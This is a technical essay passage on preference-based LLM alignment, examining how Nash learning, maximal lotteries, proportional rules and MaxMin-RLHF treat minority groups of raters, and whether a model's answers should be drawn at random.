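Tsai and colleagues say they did not test how DNO handles intransitive preferences. The headline scores for SPPO, INPO and MNPO are averages over all prompts, so we can't tell from them whether the gains came from prompts with cyclic preferences. To find out, researchers could sample many responses to each test prompt, compare every pair in both orders, and separate the prompts that have no Condorcet winner. They could then train strong opponents against a game-based model and a well-tuned iterated DPO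 model. If the equilibrium objective causes the gains, the game-based model should be harder to beat, mainly on the prompts without a Condorcet winner.

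## What happens to minority groups of raters?

Suppose 51% of people prefer response A and 49% prefer response B. The maximal lottery always gives A, so nearly half the people never get the response they prefer. A reward-maximizing policy with no KL penalty does the same, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses this case to criticize both methods. If two people in a hundred switched their preference from A to B, both policies would always give B.

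How much this matters depends on whether the same people lose on every prompt. If opinions on different prompts are unrelated, everyone gets their preferred response about 51% of the time. If the same 51% agree on every prompt, they always get their way and the other 49% never do. The win rate averaged over people is 51% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Because each prompt is a separate game, losing on one never gives a group more weight on the next.

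Data preparation can remove a minority's votes before training starts. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair and treat the other votes as noise. A 51% preference then looks unanimous, and no training method can recover the other 49%.

### Protection from the reference policy

A KL penalty seems to solve the problem, because it can keep a narrow majority from taking over completely. The earlier formula for two responses shows how much this depends on the settings:

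| People who prefer A | Reference policy gives A | τ | Trained policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 51% | 90% | 0.1 | 90.9% |
| 51% | 10% | 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 51% | 50% | 0.01 | 73.1% |
| 70% | 50% | 0.1 | 88.1% |

B does well in the first row because the reference policy already gave it half the time. With the same 49% of people preferring B, it appears about 9% of the time if the reference policy gives it 10% of the time, and about 89% if the reference policy gives it 90%. A minority of 30% gets its response only 12% of the time, even when the reference policy gives both responses equally often. As shown earlier, the reward-maximizing policy with β = 0.4 gives the same result as the first row, so the protection there does not come from the game.

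### Does a mixed equilibrium represent minorities?

Liu and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes several responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. A policy that always gives the same response y can be an equilibrium only if no other response beats y, and without ties that makes y the Condorcet winner. Condorcet winners become rare under their Luce model, as noted earlier, so they conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without any penalty. The result still holds if some labelers have arbitrary rankings, as long as more than half follow the Luce model.

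That condition leaves out the case that threatens minorities most, in which more than half of the people share a favorite. That favorite is the Condorcet winner however many other responses there are. The Luce model makes a shared majority favorite almost impossible when there are many responses. With 1,000 responses whose weights differ by at most a factor of two, a person ranks any particular response first at most 0.2% of the time.

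Even when the equilibrium does mix, its probabilities follow the majority margins and not the sizes of the groups. The earlier example with 100 people shows how far apart the two can be:

| Ranking | Share of people | Lottery gives their favorite | Lottery gives their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48% | 2% | 94% |
| B, C, A | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| C, A, B | 49% | 94% | 4% |

Two groups of almost equal size get opposite treatment. If a, b and c are the shares of people who rank A, B and C first in a cycle like this one, and each is below one half, the lottery is

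P(A) = 1 − 2c, P(B) = 1 − 2a, P(C) = 1 − 2b.

The probability of A does not depend directly on how many people rank A first. If some people switch from the second ranking to the first, a rises and b falls, but A becomes no more likely. Instead, C becomes more likely, even though it is the last choice of the group that grew. Once a exceeds one half, the lottery always selects A.

Liu and colleagues describe a cycle of four responses in which the equilibrium never gives one of them. Three equal groups with the rankings D > A > B > C, B > C > D > A, and C > A > B > D produce exactly those majorities. A mixed equilibrium makes the policy hard to beat, but it is a poor guide to what the groups want. This one gives A, B and C a third of the time each, so people often get A, which nobody ranks first, and never get D, the favorite of a third of them.

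A minority is sometimes better off with a fitted score. In the earlier five-person example, the Nash policy always gives A, the last choice of two people, while the reward-maximizing policy gives B, which nobody ranks last. But the minority cannot rely on this, because B wins only if the developers include C often enough in the comparisons.

### Can a different payoff match the population?

Shi and colleagues ask whether some other payoff could make the equilibrium reflect the whole population. Their target, which they take from a 2024 paper by Xiao and others, is

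π\*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where r is the Bradley–Terry score. With two responses and a 51% majority, the target gives them 51% and 49% of the time. If people's rankings follow the Luce model, the target gives every response exactly as often as people rank it first.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the preference between two responses depends only on the ratio of their target probabilities. Shi and colleagues therefore consider payoffs of the form f(π\*(y) / π\*(y′)) for two different responses, and a constant C when both players give the same response. They require f to be smooth, and neither f nor C may depend on the target or the number of responses. They prove that no such payoff makes the target the unique equilibrium for every target.

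For the target to be the only equilibrium, it must earn the same payoff against every response the opponent could give. When there are at least five responses, this can hold for every target only if f(t) = a + b log t + c/t for some constants a, b and c. The target's payoff against y is then

K − b log π\*(y) + [C − a + c(n − 1)] π\*(y),

where K is the same for every y. The payoff is constant only if b = 0 and C = a − c(n − 1). But C cannot change with n, so c must be zero and C must equal a. Every payoff in the game is then the same number, which makes every policy an equilibrium.

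Shi and colleagues point out that the conditions above can be satisfied if the payoffs may depend on n, by setting a = b = 0, c = −1 and C = n − 1. This is of little use for a language model, which has too many possible responses to count.

The theorem also doesn't cover games with a KL penalty. As the comparison of the two policies showed, a game with log-odds payoffs and a penalty has the same solution as reward maximization when the Bradley–Terry formula holds. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, that solution is exactly the target. Xiao and others also reach the target by modifying the RLHF objective. But sampling uniformly from all texts gives mostly gibberish, and with any other reference policy the result again depends on what the model did before training.

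### Rules that follow group sizes

Random dictatorship picks a randomly drawn person's favorite, so each group decides the outcome with probability equal to its share of the population. It can't be computed from pairwise preferences, because they don't determine how many people rank each option first. Suppose half of one population ranks A above B above C and the other half ranks C above B above A. In a second population, half rank B above A above C and half rank C above A above B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but A is the favorite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second.

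Even if a developer asked raters for their favorites directly, the rule would ignore compromises, such as a response that everyone ranks second. It would also give a dangerous response 1% of the time if 1% of raters wanted it most.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a rule that approximates the group sizes from pairwise preferences. For each response, it computes the win rate against the toughest opponent,

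u(y) = min over y′ ≠ y of P(y ≻ y′),

and gives y with probability u(y) divided by the sum of all these numbers. Everyone who ranks y first also prefers it to its toughest opponent, so u(y) is an upper limit on the size of that group. With a 51% majority, the rule gives the two responses 51% and 49% of the time. In the example with 100 people, it gives A 48%, B 3% and C 49% of the time, which again matches the groups exactly.

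A group does not always get its favorite response in exact proportion to its size. In the two populations where every pair splits evenly, u is one half for all three responses, so the rule gives each one a third of the time. A group that is half the population then gets its favorite only two thirds as often as its size would suggest. In general, the rule gives each response at least 1 / Σu(y) times the share of people who rank it first. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the data.

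The guarantee can become very weak when there are many responses. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that, with n responses, no method limited to pairwise preferences can always guarantee every group more than 2/n of its share, which is 0.2% for 1,000 responses. The rule also can't always choose a Condorcet winner, since any guarantee for the 49% means sometimes giving B. A modified version gives y with probability proportional to u(y) · exp(βu(y)), so raising β moves it from proportionality toward always choosing a Condorcet winner.

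The paper measures how much proportionality lowers the win rate. The last column of the table below gives the probability of the worst-treated group's response divided by that group's share of the population, so 1 would be perfectly proportional.

| Test | Method | Win rate | Worst group's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 movies | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| 20 movies | Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| 20 movies | Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |
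| 10 colors | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| 10 colors | Proportional rule | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Answers by expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Answers by expertise | Proportional rule | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Answers by style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |
| Answers by style | Proportional rule | 84.0% | 0.50 |

The movie test used rankings from 1,297 people and measured win rates against a policy that picks each movie with equal probability. This win rate is the Borda score, which explains why RLHF does slightly better on it than Nash learning. The other tests compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with its starting version. Proportionality lowered the win rate by 18 points on movies and 24 on colors, where groups wanted different things. It lowered the win rate by less than a point on ordinary instructions, but GPT-4.1 had to sort the responses by group in that test, and its errors may have hidden part of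 the trade-off.

Proportional rules also limit what a group can gain by lying. A group with a share w of the population cannot raise the probability of its favorite above (1 + w)/2. In the movie test, a group gained 6.1 percentage points on average by misreporting under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. With β = 1, it gained less than 0.1.

### Maximizing the worst-off group's score

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, protect minorities by fitting a separate score r_g for each group g. They then look for the policy that achieves

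max over π of min over g of E[r_g(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ μ).

At each training step, the method finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the policy in that group's favor. Raters rarely come with group labels, so the method also has to find the groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats. This requires several comparisons from each rater, and the developer has to choose the number of groups.

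In the experiments, GPT-4 simulated raters with different tastes. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the other's with 70.4%. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority. The minority's figure is worse than guessing, presumably because the model applied the majority's tastes to the minority.

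Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B for three pairs of groups. Judged by the minority's tastes, policies trained on a single reward from the ten-to-one data beat the original model only 45% to 46% of the time. MaxMin-RLHF policies won 56% to 60% of the time for the same minorities, with no loss for the majority. But the MaxMin-RLHF reward models were trained on data from equal numbers of raters in each group. MaxMin-RLHF did only 2 to 8 percentage points better for the minorities than a single reward trained on equal groups. Each test used just 50 prompts, so differences of that size could easily be chance.

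The majority lost nothing in these tests because the groups' preferences were largely compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the raters wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a short positive review satisfies both. When the groups' preferences conflict, the method does not weight them by size. Suppose one group values response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other group values them the opposite way. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives A and B equally often, whether the groups make up 51% and 49% of the population or 99% and 1%.

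A more basic problem is that different groups' scores are not comparable. Adding a constant to every score in one group leaves the Bradley–Terry fit unchanged, but it can change which group counts as worst off. If we add 1 to both of the second group's scores in this example, its average is always at least 1. The first group is then never better off than the second, so the method always gives A. The comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's scores, so choosing it is a decision about fairness.

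*MPO* (2025), which is unrelated to Magnetic Preference Optimization, is about combining policies for different preferences. It notes two further obstacles: balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and training several reward models is expensive.

### The defense from average welfare

The case that Nash learning serves people well on average is stronger than the case that it serves every group. In the worst-case analysis by Gölz and colleagues, described earlier, no method has a better guarantee for average utility than the Nash policy if each person provides one comparison. The guarantee holds for any mix of groups, reference policy and KL limit. It assumes unlimited comparisons on a single prompt and utilities between 0 and 1. It also assumes that people choose more reliably when they care more, with the same reliability k for everyone, which allows a minority with strong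 preferences to win. Suppose k = 5, 60% of people value A at 0.55 and B at 0.5, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The majority picks A only 56% of the time and the minority almost always picks B, so B wins 66% of comparisons and the Nash policy always gives B. If the majority picked A every time, A would win, and average utility would be 0.33 instead of 0.7. Because the guarantee covers only average utility, a policy can meet it and still give a small group nothing.

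### Sensitivity to who the raters are

The equilibrium can change abruptly when the mix of raters changes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* gives an example in which English and Spanish speakers compare three AI models. In both groups, 80% prefer Model 1 to Model 2, and 80% prefer Model 2 to Model 3. But 80% of English speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 3, while 80% of Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to Model 1. By the formula for a cycle of three, the lottery for the combined group is:

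| English speakers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 45.5% | 9.1% | 45.5% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who recruits slightly too many English speakers would drop Model 3 entirely, although Spanish speakers prefer it to Model 1 by four to one.

The paper's remedy is a robust lottery, which achieves

max over p of min over M and q of pᵀMq,

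where M ranges over every table of majority margins that the analyst considers plausible. If any mix of the two languages is plausible, the robust lottery gives Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 one third. It wins at least 40% of comparisons in both groups against any opponent, whereas always giving Model 1 guarantees only 20%. Model 2 helps because it beats Model 3, which is the strongest opponent of Model 1 among Spanish speakers. Unlike the scores in MaxMin-RLHF, win rates have the same scale in every group, so there is no zero point to choose.

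The paper also divided votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) into four groups by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery always selected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and had a higher win rate in its worst group than the ordinary lottery had in its own. These are lotteries over models, but the same calculation would work for a list of responses to one prompt.

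Robustness protects a minority only when the developer is unsure which group is larger. Suppose the developer estimates that 51% of people prefer A to B, but considers anything from 49% to 53% plausible. The robust lottery gives A 75% of the time. If the plausible range is 50.5% to 51.5%, the lottery always gives A, because the paper proves that a response that wins under every plausible table takes all the probability.

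Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their robust version of Nash learning can also handle differences between rater populations, though only indirectly. Their set of plausible preferences contains every table whose KL divergence from the estimate, summed over all pairs, is at most a chosen number ρ, whether or not a different mix of groups could produce that table. In the example with two languages, if the estimate comes from a population with 51% English speakers, ρ must be about 0.2 to include a population of only Spanish speakers. But the same ρ would also allow Model 1's win rate against Model 2 to fall from 80% to 52%, which no mix of the two groups could produce, since the rate is 80% in both.

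The policy therefore has to guard against impossible changes, but a smaller ρ would leave it exposed to some changes that could happen. However, when Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on movie review continuations with several groups of annotators, it beat Nash-MD under most of the altered preferences they tried. Unlike the robust lottery, it also doesn't require the developer to know which group each rater belongs to.

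## Should a model's outputs be a lottery over responses?

If no response beats all the others by majority, Nash learning trains the model to pick among several at random. One can accept the mathematics of maximal lotteries and still doubt that users should get their answers by chance. Randomizing is easiest to defend on questions of taste, and hardest when some of the responses the model might pick are false or harmful.

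### The case for randomizing

A language model already draws its responses at random, so *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes a trained model as a probabilistic social choice function, a rule that turns a population's preferences into a probability distribution over options. On this view, developers only have to decide on the lottery's odds. RLHF with a KL penalty also produces a lottery, but its odds come partly from the pretrained model and aren't guaranteed to match anyone's preferences.

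Randomizing also treats tied options alike. Brandl and colleagues point out that when voters are split evenly between two options, no deterministic rule can choose one without violating basic fairness conditions. They follow Condorcet in treating a cycle as a kind of tie. The preferences of Ana, Ben and Chloe are symmetric, so they give no reason to single out any response. Halpern and colleagues note that any deterministic target has to break the cycle somewhere. Reward-based training that settles on one color by chance, as it did in the favorite-color experiment, is also a lottery, but with one draw for the whole population.

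People may also prefer a lottery to a guaranteed compromise. In *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, Zeckhauser (1969) describes two parties that together hold a majority in a race for mayor. They might agree on a fifty-fifty lottery between Smith and Jones, because without an agreement Brown would win. Zeckhauser argues that refusing to consider lotteries can lead to outcomes that many people find inequitable and perhaps even inefficient.

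The political scientist William Riker and the economist Roger Myerson objected that a random outcome cannot purely express voters' will, because chance has nothing to do with their preferences. Rivest and Shen reply that deterministic tie-breaks, such as alphabetical order, are also arbitrary, and that voters would on average prefer the winners of some other rule to the winners these tie-breaks choose. This shows that the lottery is hard to beat, but not why a user should care. A rock-paper-scissors player randomizes to stay unpredictable to an opponent, whereas a person asking a model for advice isn't trying to beat it.

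If all that matters is people's average utility, randomizing never helps. The average utility of a mixture lies between those of its parts, so at least one response in the mixture does as well as the mixture. A lottery can still be a sensible hedge when the developer doesn't know the utilities, which is the case covered by Gölz and colleagues' worst-case guarantee. The other possible justification is fairness. The economist Peter Diamond raised this point in 1967 against John Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism, as Piller recounts in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Harsanyi's axioms imply that a lottery between two equally good options is as good as either one. Diamond thought the lottery was better if the options benefited different people.

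### What makes a lottery fair

The philosopher John Broome explains Diamond's judgment with a theory in which a person has a claim to a good if somebody owes it to them, and fairness requires treating equal claims equally. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single dose of a drug. Giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but wasteful. Giving it to one by lottery is second best in fairness, because the patients get equal chances but unequal outcomes. Piller stresses that a lottery is justified only if the benefit of using the drug outweighs this loss of fairness. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) explains that Broome recommends a weighted lottery when claims differ in strength.

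The odds in a maximal lottery usually differ from those Broome's theory requires. *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (Lazenby, 2014) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one, where all six have equal claims. According to Broome, the fairest procedure is to toss a coin, since everyone then has the same chance. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the same reasoning leads to a coin toss, whereas the maximal lottery always gives A. Broome also holds that satisfying more claims is better, but that is a reason to choose A outright. The maximal lottery gives everyone an equal chance only in special cases, such as an exact tie or the symmetric cycle among Ana, Ben and Chloe.

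Answers also differ from drugs in not being scarce. A model can give A to one user and B to another, so if each user's preference is known, there is nothing to ration. A lottery makes more sense if everyone has to receive the same response, such as a notice to all the residents of a building, or if the user's preference is unknown. Even then, the raters set the odds, and they are often not the people who receive the answer.

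The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries without relying on claims. A lottery keeps bad reasons, such as a developer's fondness for one side of a dispute, from affecting a decision. It also keeps out good reasons, so it suits decisions where no good reasons remain for choosing one option over another. A maximal lottery keeps reasons out only in part. The developer cannot influence the draw, but still chooses the raters and the candidate responses, which affect the odds.

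### One user, one draw

A lottery that is fair before the draw can look unfair afterward. If the model gives Ben his last choice, the chance he had of getting his favorite does not make that response any better. Lazenby argues that Broome is wrong to weigh fair chances against fair outcomes, and that fair chances should matter only once the outcome is as fair as possible. A developer who agrees would first look for a response that serves everyone about equally, and randomize only if there isn't one.

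The objection is weaker when decisions are repeated. Brandl and colleagues think that lotteries suit decisions that a group makes often, such as where coworkers have lunch or which song a radio station plays next. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, and for each one the model picks between two responses with equal probability. There is about a 96% chance that the user will get the response they prefer between 40 and 60 times. Someone who asks a single question about a medical treatment gets no such averaging. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that when a decision is not repeated, cautious people may choose a sure outcome over a lottery with a better average.

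Each draw is independent of the ones before it, so a user can have a run of bad luck. Lazenby thinks that someone who has already had a chance has a weaker case for the next one. A model with a record of each user's past responses could go further and rotate through the tied responses, so that every user gets each one equally often.

Independent draws also mean that two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable in applications that require consistency and reliability. It hardly matters for a poem, but it matters a great deal if two people with identical incomes ask whether they qualify for a benefit. Developers can limit the inconsistency by drawing less often:

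| When the model draws | One user asks twice | Two users ask the same question |
|---|---|---|
| For every response | Answers may differ | Answers may differ |
| Once for each user and prompt | Same answer | Answers may differ |
| Once for each prompt | Same answer | Same answer |

All three options have the same odds before the draw. But if the system draws once per prompt, the same people lose every time the question comes up, and an opponent who learns the result can win two thirds of the comparisons in the cycle among Ana, Ben and Chloe. Rewording the question also leads to a new draw unless the system recognizes paraphrases.

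### Decoding can remove the mixture

Even if a model has learned the right mixture of responses perfectly, users may not get that mixture, because the odds also depend on the decoding temperature, which developers or their customers choose when they run the model. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favor likely tokens, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

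In the earlier example with ten people, the maximal lottery is 20% y₁, 20% y₂ and 60% y₃. If each response is a single token, lowering the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 81.8% | 55.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |

Always choosing the most likely option can work well in practice. Rivest and Shen tested a deterministic version of their voting system that does this, meant for people who object to chance. In their 10,000 simulated elections, voters preferred its winners to the Borda winners by an average margin of 0.53 percentage points, about twice the lottery's lead. The deterministic version also did better than the lottery against four other common rules, though none of those rules was designed to beat it.

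For longer responses, decoding at T = 0 may not give the most likely recommendation. Suppose a model advises accepting a job 60% of the time, split evenly among four opening words, so each has a probability of 15%. The other 40% of the time it advises declining, always with the same opening word. Decoding at T = 0 picks the most likely opening word, so it always advises declining. Developers can avoid such surprises by training and testing the policy at the temperature they plan to use, but no training can produce a mixture at T = 0.

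### How people judge decisions made by chance

People often accept that a coin toss is fair but still don't want to use one. In several experiments reported in *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010), participants strongly opposed tossing a coin to settle dilemmas in which they agreed that no decisive argument favored either option. They found it especially inappropriate in cases of life and death, even when they thought that everyone involved should have the same chance of being saved. Keren and Teigen suggest that tossing a coin seems to conflict with the idea that a decision-maker should have reasons and take responsibility.

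In politics, people accept chance mainly for breaking exact ties. Rivest and Shen list three American examples from 2009 and 2010: candidates drew cards for a council seat in Cave Creek, Arizona; a coin toss decided the mayor of Wendell, Idaho; and officials in Sealy, Texas, used dice. A Condorcet cycle is a less obvious tie, and Felsenthal and Machover doubted that the public would accept chance to resolve one. Brandl and colleagues expect many people would see a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of democracy, but think a small group choosing its next meeting place might welcome one.

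Choosing a chatbot's answer is usually more like choosing a meeting place than choosing a president, and users do not see the random draw, so they may mind it less than Keren and Teigen's participants minded a coin toss. But users who take the answer for the model's considered judgment might object if they learned that a different draw would have produced the opposite advice.

### Letting a second policy respond

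Stackelberg learning, the method of Pásztor and colleagues, avoids the need to randomize by having the players move in turn. One policy, the Leader, commits to a response. A second policy, the Follower, sees that response and tries to give a better one. Without KL penalties, the Leader π and the Follower ω solve

max over π of min over ω of E[P(y ≻ y′)],

where y comes from π and y′ comes from ω after it has seen y. The Leader gains nothing by randomizing, because the Follower always sees the result of the draw. Its best choice is the response with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. In a cycle like the one among Ana, Ben and Chloe but with groups of unequal size, that is the favorite of the largest group.

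Voting theorists call the Leader's rule minimax, and it can select a bad response. In the earlier case, A, B and C form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, and D loses to each of them by 48 to 52. A, B and C each win only a third of the comparisons with their toughest opponent, while D wins 48%. The Leader therefore always gives D, although a majority prefers each of the other responses to it. Such cases may be rare, since in Rivest and Shen's simulations voters preferred the lottery's winner to the minimax winner by an average margin of less than 0.02 percentage points.

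The Follower is useful when a user rejects the first answer. Suppose the three groups are equally large and the user wants A. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. If the Leader starts at random and the Follower then moves around the cycle, two responses include A 67% of the time and three always include it. But a model that drew at random without repeating itself would do just as well here. The Follower should have a larger advantage when there are many responses and most of them are poor.

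Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with this method and used a learned preference model as the judge. The Leader tied with a model trained by Nash-MD-PG, and the judge preferred the Follower's revision to the Leader's answer 60.5% of the time. When the Nash-trained model revised its own answers, the judge preferred the revision only 49.3% of the time, so the extra training helped. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the Follower's revisions raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 35.0% to 44.6% but lowered accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 71.7% to 61.9%. Pásztor and colleagues list as a limitation that the Follower learns what the population prefers and gets no feedback from the individual user.

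### Several views, or a different answer for each user

A single response can include several positions. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that present a range of reasonable views side by side and others that distill them into a consensus statement. For the question about the job abroad, the model could list the considerations, make a tentative recommendation and end with a question. Developers can add this combined answer to the responses being compared. If it is the Condorcet winner, the model doesn't need a lottery. But raters may dislike its length.

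A model could also give each view a share of the answer's length, as with the budget proposals earlier, but the maximal lottery's probabilities are a poor guide to those shares. In the earlier example with 100 people, the favorite of 48 people would get 2% of the text.

Matching the answer to the user avoids the cycle if each person's preferences are consistent. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit a separate reward model to each group of raters, or that estimate an individual's tastes from a few comparisons. Ana would then always get A and Ben B. But users may encounter fewer unfamiliar ideas and become more confident in what they already think, so some researchers want to limit personalization. Without information about the user, the model can sample from the group-specific policies. Halpern and colleagues think this is particularly useful for creative work, where aligned models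 tend to repeat a few high-scoring responses.

### Letting the choice change over time

A model could use the urn process of Brandl and Brandt as a compromise between consistency and chance. It would give every user the latest winner until the next round of voting, so people who ask at the same time would get the same answer. Over many rounds, each response would win about as often as its probability in the maximal lottery.

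As people join, leave or change their minds, the urn also keeps moving toward the lottery for the current population. In any one round, a voter who cares only about that round's winner has no reason to lie. *Jackpot!* suggests the process as a starting point for keeping models in line with changing values, provided the model doesn't shift so abruptly that it becomes unstable or easy to exploit.

A large urn changes slowly. Suppose there are two responses to a prompt, A and B, and 1,000 balls, and in one round out of 100, someone gives a random ball a random label. If 60% of people prefer A, the urn settles with about 99% of the balls labeled A. If opinion then reverses, it takes more than 9,000 rounds on average for this single prompt before half of the balls are labeled B.

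Brandl and Brandt also warn that a poor option can win some rounds, because the random relabeling gives every option a chance of being drawn. In the same example, B wins about 1% of the rounds when 60% of people prefer A. If everyone prefers A, B can win only when both balls are labeled B, which happens about once in 160,000 rounds.

### Different kinds of prompts

The case for a lottery is strongest in matters of taste. If a user asks for a cat name, no answer is wrong, variety is welcome, and users don't all need the same name. But the lottery is only a fallback for when the model doesn't know what the user wants. If the user has asked for a short name, the model should give one, whatever the population prefers.

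Contested values are different, because a lottery could lead the model to argue for legal euthanasia to one user and against it to the next. Each user would get a one-sided answer without knowing it. In Piller's example, children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing may refuse to draw lots because they would rather stay at home than see a sibling win. Partisans might likewise prefer a model that endorses neither side. The children miss the outing, but partisans would still get a useful answer, because the model can explain both positions without giving a verdict. This gives the two sides equal outcomes, which Lazenby considers more important than equal chances.

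Whether a factual answer is correct doesn't depend on preferences, though the choice among correct explanations is a matter of taste. Suppose the evidence makes A 50% likely to be true, and B and C 25% likely each. A model that always answers A is right half the time. If it draws answers in proportion to those probabilities, it is right 37.5% of the time, and if it chooses among the three with equal probability, a third of the time. The best response is therefore to answer A and state the uncertainty. A cycle among factual answers suggests that the raters are guessing or judging style, so the developer should check the facts.

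On safety questions, a lottery can give some users a harmful answer even if it does well on average. The comparisons don't measure how much damage a bad response could do. Rare responses are easy to miss in testing. If the model gives a harmful response 2% of the time, a tester needs about 150 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. For single-token answers like those in the earlier example with 100 people, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would cut a 2% response to about 0.05%, but about 450 in a million users would still receive it.

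A safer approach is to rule out harmful responses before computing the lottery. If the lottery would have included any of them, removing them changes the odds of the rest. In a cycle of three, for example, removing one response means the model always gives whichever of the other two the majority prefers.
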